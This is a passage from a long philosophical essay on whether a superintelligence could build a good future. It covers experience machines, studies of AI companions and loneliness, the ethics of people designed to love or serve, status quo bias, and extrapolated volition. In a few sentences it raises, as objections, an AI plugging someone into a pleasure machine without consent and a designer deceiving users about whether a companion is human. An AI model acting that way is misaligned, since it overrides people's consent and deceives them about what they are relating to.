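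Critics call this the "freebie problem". Suppose you are 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If the two lives are equally pleasant, your 5% doubt is enough to make you choose the real one, because you give up no pleasure by doing so. Another objection is that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and that most said in their own words that reality matters in itself. That is a good answer to the second objection, but a choice between equally pleasant lives still can't show whether people care about reality a lot or only a little.

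When both versions of Boris's choice offered equal pleasure, about 90% of people chose reality, and when the machine offered far more pleasure, about 45% did. If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly 10% of people gave reality no weight, 45% valued it but would give it up for enough pleasure, and 45% would keep it even then. These figures are only rough because one group was students and the other was online workers. They fit the view in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) that people facing these choices are weighing one good against another. A better experiment would increase the machine's pleasure in steps and record when each person switched.

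Status quo bias therefore partly explains why a large majority refuse Nozick's machine, but it doesn't account for all of the preference for reality. Neither Boris nor the students judging his choice in Weijers's study had a familiar life to protect, yet nearly half of the students still chose the less pleasant real life for him. The bias does undermine the idea that nearly everyone would refuse the machine no matter what it offered.

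Smith also doubted that a questionnaire can test the machine, because people filling one in aren't facing the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people may judge better when they are calm. Smith is right if the goal is to predict what people would choose. In Weijers's survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, though he hadn't yet corrected for the number of traits he tested. If the machines existed, salesmen would presumably target such people. Calm matters more when the question is what makes a life good, but it doesn't help someone who can't imagine a machine that works.

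Even a perfect survey couldn't refute a hedonist, who can explain the love of truth as a habit that usually makes people happier, much as Crisp explained the dislike of false friendship. Survey answers still matter to anyone who, like Yudkowsky, relies on what people endorse on reflection, and they give a designer a reason to ask people first. People who want the machine can say yes, but someone whom an AI plugs in without asking can never object, because she doesn't know it has happened.

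## Can made-to-order companions replace other people?

Much of what people would miss in Nozick's tank is the particular people they know, but some have nobody to miss. Some people never find a partner, and others outlive everyone who knew them well. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that about a third of people in industrialised countries are lonely, and cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death.

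A superintelligence could give people companions who share their interests, laugh at their jokes and never tire of them. For a ninety-year-old whose friends have all died, the realistic alternative may be having no company. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that today's AI companions are cheap and can reach people who live far from others or can't easily leave home. They report that one such app, Replika, has 2.5 million active users, and that about half its users have a romantic relationship with the AI.

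### The volcano lair

Yudkowsky published *Interpersonal Entanglement* in January 2009, the day before "Failed Utopia #4-2". It opens with a chat room remark that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be "a vast increase in standard of living for most of humanity". Yudkowsky half-seriously treats the lair as a minimum standard, so anyone whose vision of the future is less fun should build the lair instead. He thinks this rules out a surprising number of proposals, including the Christian heaven.

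By "catgirl" he means a romantic partner with no consciousness, and he has "catboys" in mind too. A friend once told him that he wanted to spend a million years with catgirls and would alter his brain if he got bored. Two years later the friend had changed his mind without meeting one. Yudkowsky puts that down to the pull of a vivid fantasy and the difficulty of grasping how long a million years is. His general objection would apply even if the friend had never tired of them:

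1. Other minds are the most complicated things people deal with. Nobody notices, because brains do the work automatically. A child who struggles with long division can tell at once that her mother is pretending not to be angry.
2. Love uses more of this ability than anything else. It can involve being kind to friends and family, negotiating with allies and outsmarting rivals. Sympathy also ties the two people together, since each smiles and winces when the other does.
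3. Desire draws people into all this. A partner without a mind would satisfy the desire and leave out the entanglement.
4. The most complex thing people do would then disappear from their lives, and human life would become simpler, much as it would if people lost the desire for novelty.

One reader replied that a companion could be as complicated as its designer liked. A chess computer doesn't know it is playing, yet the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. An AI that wanted its owner to flourish might design a partner who was harder to live with than a person. If a program can behave like a person without feeling anything, this is a good answer to the third and fourth steps.

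It does not answer the point about sympathy. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that someone who sympathises with a thing that has no feelings is either deceiving herself or has stopped caring whether the feelings are real. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with not caring. Yudkowsky admits he can't quite argue that his wish for humans to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

### Would people stop looking for each other?

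Another reader thought an occasional catgirl would not harm someone in a happy relationship. The worry is that companions will replace human partners, which could happen even if everyone preferred humans.

Suppose that a good human relationship scores 100, a made-to-order companion 60 and living alone 0. The time and rejection involved in looking for a partner take away 16 points, and the search succeeds 80% of the time if everyone else is looking too. Without companions, someone who looks can expect 0.8 × 100 − 16 = 64. With a companion to fall back on, she can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 16 = 76, so companions make everybody better off.

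Suppose that only a fraction *p* of other people are still looking, which cuts her chance of success to 0.8*p*. Success is worth 40 points more than a companion, so looking is worthwhile only if 0.8*p* × 40 is more than 16. That requires more than half of the others to still be looking. Without companions, the threshold would be a fifth. Once more than half have given up, the rest do better to give up too. Everyone then has a companion and scores 60, which is less than the 64 they could expect before companions existed.

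The numbers are invented, but they support an argument for Yudkowsky's view that doesn't depend on his tastes, because each person who stops looking makes it harder for the others. This is a reason to make looking easier, but not a good enough reason to ban companions, since nobody has a duty to stay available to strangers. Some readers suggested an AI matchmaker. If one reduced the effort of looking to 4 points, looking would be worthwhile until only an eighth of the others remained.

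### Moving people's desires closer together

Yudkowsky thinks a matchmaker would not be enough, because men's and women's desires differ on average. He attributes this to evolution, since a mother has to invest at least nine months in a child, while a father might invest only a few minutes, though many invest far more. If 100 men want sex three times a week on average and 100 women want it twice on average, the differences within the couples will add up to at least 100 a week, however the matchmaker pairs them.

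He would rather make a few small changes to the behaviour or desires of both sexes. He bets that this could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population, while people would still love someone who wasn't made for them. In the comments he imagines a bargain in which men get better at reading women's minds and women's desire rises so that men's needn't fall as much. In the example, raising the women's average to 2.9 would cut the minimum difference from 100 to 10.

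The fool's ban on altering minds kept the AI on Mars from using this option. The option is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice to change the environment before changing people, because a made-to-order partner alters no one's mind. He seems to think that slightly changing two people is less bad than losing what they have together. That is plausible for a couple who choose the change, but a woman who is content with her level of desire has no problem to fix. The 90% is also a guess, and nudges would do little for the ninety-year-old, who needs company more than a better match.

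### Evidence from today's chatbots

A companion that feels nothing can only appear to give affection. Today's chatbots are the closest thing to such a companion, and De Freitas and colleagues describe them as incapable of real emotion or concern.

In one of these researchers' experiments, people chatted with an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did and more than the videos. In another, it kept reducing loneliness over a week, by more than people had predicted. A third compared the companion with an unsympathetic AI assistant and a very limited chatbot. The companion helped partly because it conversed well, but mainly because people felt heard. The researchers controlled who did what, so these results show that the chatbot caused the relief. However, they measured relief only over minutes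 or days, and the human conversation partner was not an old friend.

Longer contact with the same person may work better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which people texted every day with either a chatbot or another person chosen at random, and texting with a person relieved their loneliness more. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

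In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all. By the end, people were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

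People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, and becoming lonelier may have led some of them to talk more. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, which supports firmer conclusions about its effects, and those differences were tiny. People who discussed personal topics finished a little lonelier than those who could discuss anything, though less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users finished a little less lonely than text users. Even these estimates are not purely causal, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the type of chatbot affected. On average, people typed for 4.35 minutes a day and talked to the expressive voice for 6.16.

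*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teens in which 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. That figure doesn't show whether the companions helped them or took the place of friends.

These chatbots are all much cruder than what a superintelligence could make. Better companions would remember more and converse better, so the experiments probably underestimate how much loneliness they could relieve. But even with better companions, it may still matter whether people believe they are talking to a human. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues asked 725 people to describe a recent emotional experience, and told some that an AI would reply and others that another participant would. An AI wrote every reply, but people who thought the reply came from a human found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations.

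Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a different AI model, and found a difference of 0.47. Both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10, so people who knew they were hearing from an AI still valued what it wrote. The groups differed little on whether the writer had understood them, but more on whether the writer shared their feelings and cared about them.

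Because an AI wrote the replies in both groups, better writing wouldn't necessarily close this gap. The gap might close if people got used to AI companions or came to believe that AIs have feelings. A designer could also close it by lying, which would put the user in Ruth's position. Otherwise, the companion would have to be someone who really cares.

### People created to want you

A superintelligence might be able to create a conscious person who loves you. You could sympathise with her feelings, and Yudkowsky's complaint about loving something empty would no longer apply. But her interests would also count, and creating her might wrong her.

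The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to order at the push of a button. He defends using it to make someone who loves doing laundry. He argues that we didn't choose the desires evolution gave us, and we don't think that makes us unfree. The person who loves laundry could reflect on that desire and resist it, as Gandhi resisted hunger. Nobody has brainwashed her, since she had no earlier desires. And she can't complain that she would have been better off as a sculptor, because the sculptor button would have made a different person.

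That last argument also implies that the miller's daughter doesn't harm her first child by promising him to Rumpelstiltskin, an example Petersen himself mentions. She makes the promise in return for help that lets her marry the king, so the child would never have existed without it. Yet the promise still seems wrong.

Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, extends his defence to artificial sexual partners with human intelligence. He thinks nobody should own them and they must be free to do as they like. Even so, he finds it "at least a bit shady" to design someone who wants only one particular person and could never be happy with anyone else. Many people would order such a partner. Designing her that way would also be cruel if the person turned her down, and Yudkowsky expected some men on Mars to reject the women the AI had made for them. Petersen recommends caution while reasonable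 people disagree, because missing out on some happy lives is a much smaller mistake than creating a new race of slaves.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler who shares all his owner's opinions and would gladly burn off his legs to make the owner smile. His abilities match his owner's, so his life matters as much, but he can't see that. His desires also depend entirely on his owner's. If the owner changes his mind for no reason, Jeeves must change his too, and if the owner dies, Jeeves has nothing left to want. They propose that designers give such beings a proper sense of their own worth and enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps change their own. On this view, a companion created to adore you has not chosen you the way a person does who grew up, met other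 people and then fell in love with you.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, applies the argument to Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara devotes herself to a girl named Josie and ends up in a junkyard, perfectly satisfied. Schwitzgebel calls creating Klara a "beautiful, pleasant atrocity". He concedes that he has little to offer a classical utilitarian, who would see plenty of pleasure and hardly any suffering in Klara's life.

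Not everyone accepts Petersen's conditions either. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers an AI servant that is joyful, is free to leave and has never had any other desires. He compares it to a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. Even if she is happy, she hardly governs her own life, and the servant has fewer independent desires than she does. However, Bales suspects that a created person could be autonomous if her maker chose her goals for her own good and left her plenty of freedom in how she pursued them.

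These objections apply more to obedience than to love. A designer could create a woman who has her own work, opinions and self-respect, and who tends to be drawn to men like the lonely man who asked for her. But if she is free to meet others and change her mind, she may leave him. If the designer guarantees that she will stay, she is much closer to Klara.

Designers may also be unable to tell whether a companion is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza would avoid creating any AI whose claim to human rights is unclear. People might otherwise let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, or enslave beings who feel as much as we do. Avoiding such AIs would rule out the most convincing companions until there is a reliable test for consciousness.

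There may be room for simpler companions. Petersen mentions ones with roughly a dog's mind, affectionate and able to feel but without language. Breeders gave retrievers their love of fetching, and few people think this wrongs the dogs. A companion like that could comfort the ninety-year-old, though she couldn't talk to it about the friends she had lost.

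## Telling a mistaken paradise from a good but unfamiliar future

Many people would be troubled to see an old woman whose closest friend is a made-to-order creature with roughly a dog's mind. They may be right that something important is missing from her life, or they may just not be used to the idea. The same doubt applies to Pearce's blissful descendants, Bostrom's solved world and almost anything else a superintelligence might build.

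### Benjamin Franklin in the present

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past shocks us too, such as when men slap women in films from 1950, or when people in the sixteenth century set fire to cats for entertainment. Yudkowsky concludes that parts of a good future would disturb us because they would be better than what we know.

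A future isn't good just because it disturbs us, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all fallacies. Even if most good changes would shock us, nearly all shocking changes could still be bad. Suppose that society could change in a thousand large ways and only ten would be improvements. If eight of those ten would shock us, along with 900 of the 990 bad ones, then a shocking change has 8 chances in 908 of being an improvement, which is under 1%. A change that doesn't shock us has 2 chances in 92, or about 2%.

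Yudkowsky once tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He added any arguably good idea that offended him, and his proposal to ban textbooks came from this exercise. He found the result more attractive than his serious proposals, which he had designed to sound safe and sane, and he began to doubt some of his old views. *Building Weirdtopia*, the next post in his series, turns the exercise into a game in which the player describes a utopia, a dystopia and a "weirdtopia" for each part of life. The weirdtopia fits neither of the other two pictures but is arguably better than the utopia. In his example for science, everyone over nine understands evolution in the utopia, people think science is boring and possibly treasonous in the dystopia, and scientists keep their discoveries secret in the weirdtopia so that nobody spoils the surprise.

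Yudkowsky left other topics for his readers. One reader suggested choosing a president by lot each year without telling the person. Officials would follow the president around, write down anything that sounded like a decree, and put it into effect at the end of the year. Another reader noticed that nearly all of Yudkowsky's dystopias describe the real world.

The game can help people find out that something they took for a principle was only a habit. But Yudkowsky had to try not to get carried away by his own invention, and someone who pictures a strange world for weeks may just be getting used to it.

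A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that Franklin would be the one making the mistake. Perhaps parts of our world really are horrifying, and he would see this because his moral thinking was better than ours. Another reader replied that Franklin would object to some things that really are bad, such as nuclear weapons, and to others that only break the taboos of his time, such as gay marriage. That is probably right, but we are the ones sorting his objections. Franklin enslaved people for decades, then became president of an abolition society at 81. Given time in our world, he might drop some of his objections and persuade us of others, perhaps about farms that keep hens in cages.

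### Why described paradises put people off

Some of the shock may come from how a world is described and not from the world itself. Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. His example on Cold Takes is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and music. Each sentence of the novel's summary sounds like an improvement to Karnofsky, yet he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He finds the community even less appealing when he learns that it raises children together and disapproves of saying thank you.

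Karnofsky also asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4. Single features did much better, with "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an end to discrimination by race or gender all scoring 4.5 or more. The highest-rated utopia was built around freedom, with people doing whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. This surprised him, because most respondents were on the political left, and his government-centred utopia did very badly.

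In the winning description, everyone also feels happy and has strong friendships, so freedom may not explain its score. It also leaves out daily life, which readers can imagine however they like. Readers of a full description can't do this. If a world has ten features and each appeals to 90% of people independently, only about 35% will like all ten. People may reject a world because of one custom they could easily avoid in practice.

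The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has the opposite worry, that imagined utopias are too familiar. He calls a utopia concrete if it describes specific, human-sized improvements, like a friend's plan to sit on a pile of pizza and play video games all day. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which apes deciding whether to evolve into humans list unlimited bananas as an advantage. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but they also have music and science, which the apes could not have listed.

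Carlsmith's other kind of utopia is sublime, meaning that its description stresses how far the future lies beyond our understanding. This avoids the apes' mistake but can leave the description empty. Most people find much less to want in "eternal union with God" than in a heaven where they sing hymns and see their family again. He suggests starting from the best moments people have already had and imagining going much further in the same direction. He also expects that anyone who really understood a good future would recognise it as good, even if it were very strange. That gives a designer something to aim for, but it doesn't help people who have to judge the future before they understand it.

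### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. Its evidence that the bias is common includes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was used to. In the other group, 58.3% kept their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

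The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Suppose someone thinks that making people more intelligent would be bad for the world. Bostrom and Ord ask whether making people less intelligent would be good. Anyone who rejects both changes is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels are, so she should explain why this one is. If she can't, she probably prefers it because it is the current one.

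Yudkowsky's wish to keep some heartbreak is a good case for the test. Someone who thinks a world with less heartbreak than ours would be shallower, but denies that a world with more would be deeper, has to explain why we have the right amount now.

Bostrom and Ord list four kinds of explanation that could work:

- Evolution may have found the best value, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body.
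- Changing may cost more than it is worth, which is one reason the United States still uses miles.
- The change may risk a large loss for a small gain.
- A very large change might replace you with somebody else, so that you would not be the one to benefit.

They also have a version of the test that sets aside the difficulty of changing. A poison enters the water and slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison starts to clear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Putting poison back in the water to prevent this would be absurd, so the higher level of intelligence can't be what people object to. The same argument applies to Pearce's proposal if the poison lowers people's mood.

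The test works best on one feature of a paradise at a time and is less useful for judging whole worlds. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that its verdict is less definite when a change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Every designed paradise is a very large change. Many changes, such as moving all the men to Mars, also have no clear opposite. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to justify preferring the status quo, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

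### What people would want if they understood more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence should help humanity by acting on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". It should act only where those wishes agree.

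How far the AI may go in acting on a wish depends on how hard the wish would be to explain. Fred would accept box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was. Other wishes might make sense to him only after years of education, and he would never understand some of them. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be slow to impose wishes that present people can't understand, but quick to obey such wishes when they forbid something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant, wiser selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

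This seems to be the right kind of question to ask about Franklin, and it could also reveal mistakes that nobody alive has noticed. Yudkowsky asks what we would do if we too look like barbarians to people a few years from now, and suggests they might condemn us for caging chimpanzees or sending children to school. If people's improved wishes included not having an AI act on them, the AI would shut down or replace itself with something they preferred.

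*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether a person's improved wishes would still be their own. A hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief. A modern computer scientist may want to know whether a huge random pattern in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, eventually dies out. If enough education would turn the hunter into the scientist, an AI that acted on the scientist's wishes would be serving someone who doesn't exist, at the hunter's expense. People who learn the same facts in different company may also end up wanting different things, in which case the AI's makers would have to choose which company to assume.

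Yudkowsky's caution about distant wishes answers part of this objection, since the scientist could block actions on the hunter's behalf but could hardly start any. But the AI would then hold back from any future that present people could not understand, including good ones. Yudkowsky was not satisfied with the details, and he noted in the text that it had become obsolete two days after he wrote it.

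### Five tests that people could apply

Nobody knows how to work out what everyone would want if they were wiser, so people would have to judge a designed world by things they can observe. Five questions seem the most useful:

- Do the people who have lived there think it is good?
- Do objections to it survive when the objectors know all the facts?
- Did the designer manufacture people's approval?
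- Can people leave, or undo the change?
- Did the world come about by steps that people accepted at the time?

| | Mars in "Failed Utopia #4-2" | *Brave New World* | Our world, to Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents approve | Not at first, but probably within weeks | Almost all do | Mostly, though none of them has lived in his world |
| Informed objections survive | Yes | The Savage's do, and most citizens can't form any | Some would |
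| Approval is manufactured | Partly, through companions and surroundings | Yes, starting before birth | Partly, through schools and advertising |
| People can leave or go back | Not for decades | A few misfits go to islands | They can change laws but can't return to 1790 |
| People accepted the steps | No, it happened overnight | Mostly, after early resistance | Some steps came by vote and others by war |

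Asking residents whether their world is good gives the wrong answer for *Brave New World*, where almost everybody is happy. On Mars the answer depends on when you ask. Residents would vote against almost any sudden change on the first day, and a vote ten years later might only measure how well they had adjusted. People who have lived in both worlds seem to be better judges, but they can disagree. The Savage grew up on the reservation and hates London. His mother, Linda, grew up in London, was stranded on the reservation for years and wanted only to go back to soma.

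Giving objectors the facts works well as a test on Mars, because the AI admits that Stephen isn't making a mistake. It works less well where people disagree about values. A monk and a gambler could both know everything about Las Vegas, and the monk would still object. An objection that survives full information may therefore show only that a world is wrong for the objector, not for the people who like it.

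The question about manufactured approval separates Huxley's world from ours better than the others do, because our schools also produce people who attack the schools. But knowing where approval came from doesn't tell us whether the thing approved of is good. People can also learn to approve of something excellent, as when parents read to their children every night hoping they will come to love books.

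Being able to go back mostly protects against mistakes and is a poor way of finding them. Nobody can return to a world with smallpox, but hardly anyone thinks that counts against eradicating it. Huxley's state does better than Mars by this test because it lets its misfits live on islands, where Mond says they will meet the most interesting people in the world. Ordinary citizens don't go because their conditioning has made them dread it.

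Karnofsky argues for gradual change because someone who lived through the last 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about a present that would horrify a visitor from 300 years ago. He notes that attitudes to casual sex have moved some way towards those in Huxley's *Brave New World*, but people who want one partner for life can still have one. He thinks it is reasonable to resist a very different world until people have tried the steps leading to it.

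Yet Huxley's Controllers also moved gradually. After massacring some of their opponents, they decided that force was useless and turned to slower methods, such as conditioning, which met much less resistance. Some good changes have met fierce opposition. American slaveholders fought a war to prevent abolition, so anyone using this test must decide whose acceptance counts. When the change is a cure, people also die during the wait. If a hundred thousand people die of old age every day, more than 36 million would die during a one-year delay in introducing a treatment.

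For these reasons, each test a world fails should prompt us to ask for an explanation, as in Bostrom and Ord's test, rather than be added to a tally. The eradication of smallpox is irreversible, but this is easy to justify because nobody needs the disease back. Mond, by contrast, can justify conditioning embryos only by saying that the result is stable.

### When a future feels fine and falls short

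All five tests depend on somebody noticing a problem, but a future could lose most of its possible value without anybody noticing. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have ended war, repaired the environment and nearly eliminated animal suffering. They would approve of their society, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone has tricked or trapped them.

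Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one we could realistically reach if getting it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of that best future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best one, and argue that the common-sense utopia could fall far short of that. Its citizens might own billions of conscious digital minds that are contented but much worse off than they could have been. Its citizens might also be wrong about well-being. They might live rich lives when only pleasure matters, using resources that could have supported far more happiness, or they might fill the future with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter too, losing nearly all the value it could have had.

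Moorhouse and MacAskill think of value as a product of many factors, as in Yudkowsky's argument about fragility. For example, a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average of 0.78, but its product is only 0.02. They add that, according to nearly every moral outlook, a disaster of this kind is already happening. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to tens of billions living in misery on farms. At least some of these outlooks are probably right, yet most people are untroubled by these disasters.

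Much of their pessimism comes from scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a civilization that fills the Milky Way and stops there gets about one part in 20 billion of the value it could have had. The common-sense utopia can do much better if value has an upper limit. In one of their illustrations, it scores 0.8 on a view with a limit and 0.0001 on a view without one. But they argue that many views with a limit are demanding in another way. If good and bad things have separate limits, a civilization spread over 10^22 stars could lose more than half its value because of what happened around one of them. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt those theories before they doubt the utopia.

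They admit that their conclusion is unintuitive, since it means hoping for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many wonderful worlds. They also say that hoping for the gamble doesn't make it right to take it on everyone else's behalf.

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warns against thinking of low-scoring futures as empty. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be far better than today, and all the joy in it would be real. Someone deciding whether to live in the common-sense utopia should therefore compare it with today's world, as Yudkowsky did when he said he would probably press the button for Mars.

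A participant, Rafael, objected to the essay's picture of eutopia as a small island that a ship has to find. He would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps moving towards better waters even if it never reaches the island. He thinks those who aim for the island will probably miss it too. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should gamble everything on a slim chance of the best future, for example by giving one group all the power and hoping it chooses well. He hopes that aiming high and improving step by step will usually require the same actions. Rafael replied with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best world. A society in that position could settle into its common-sense utopia without anyone complaining, and so have no sign that it should keep looking.
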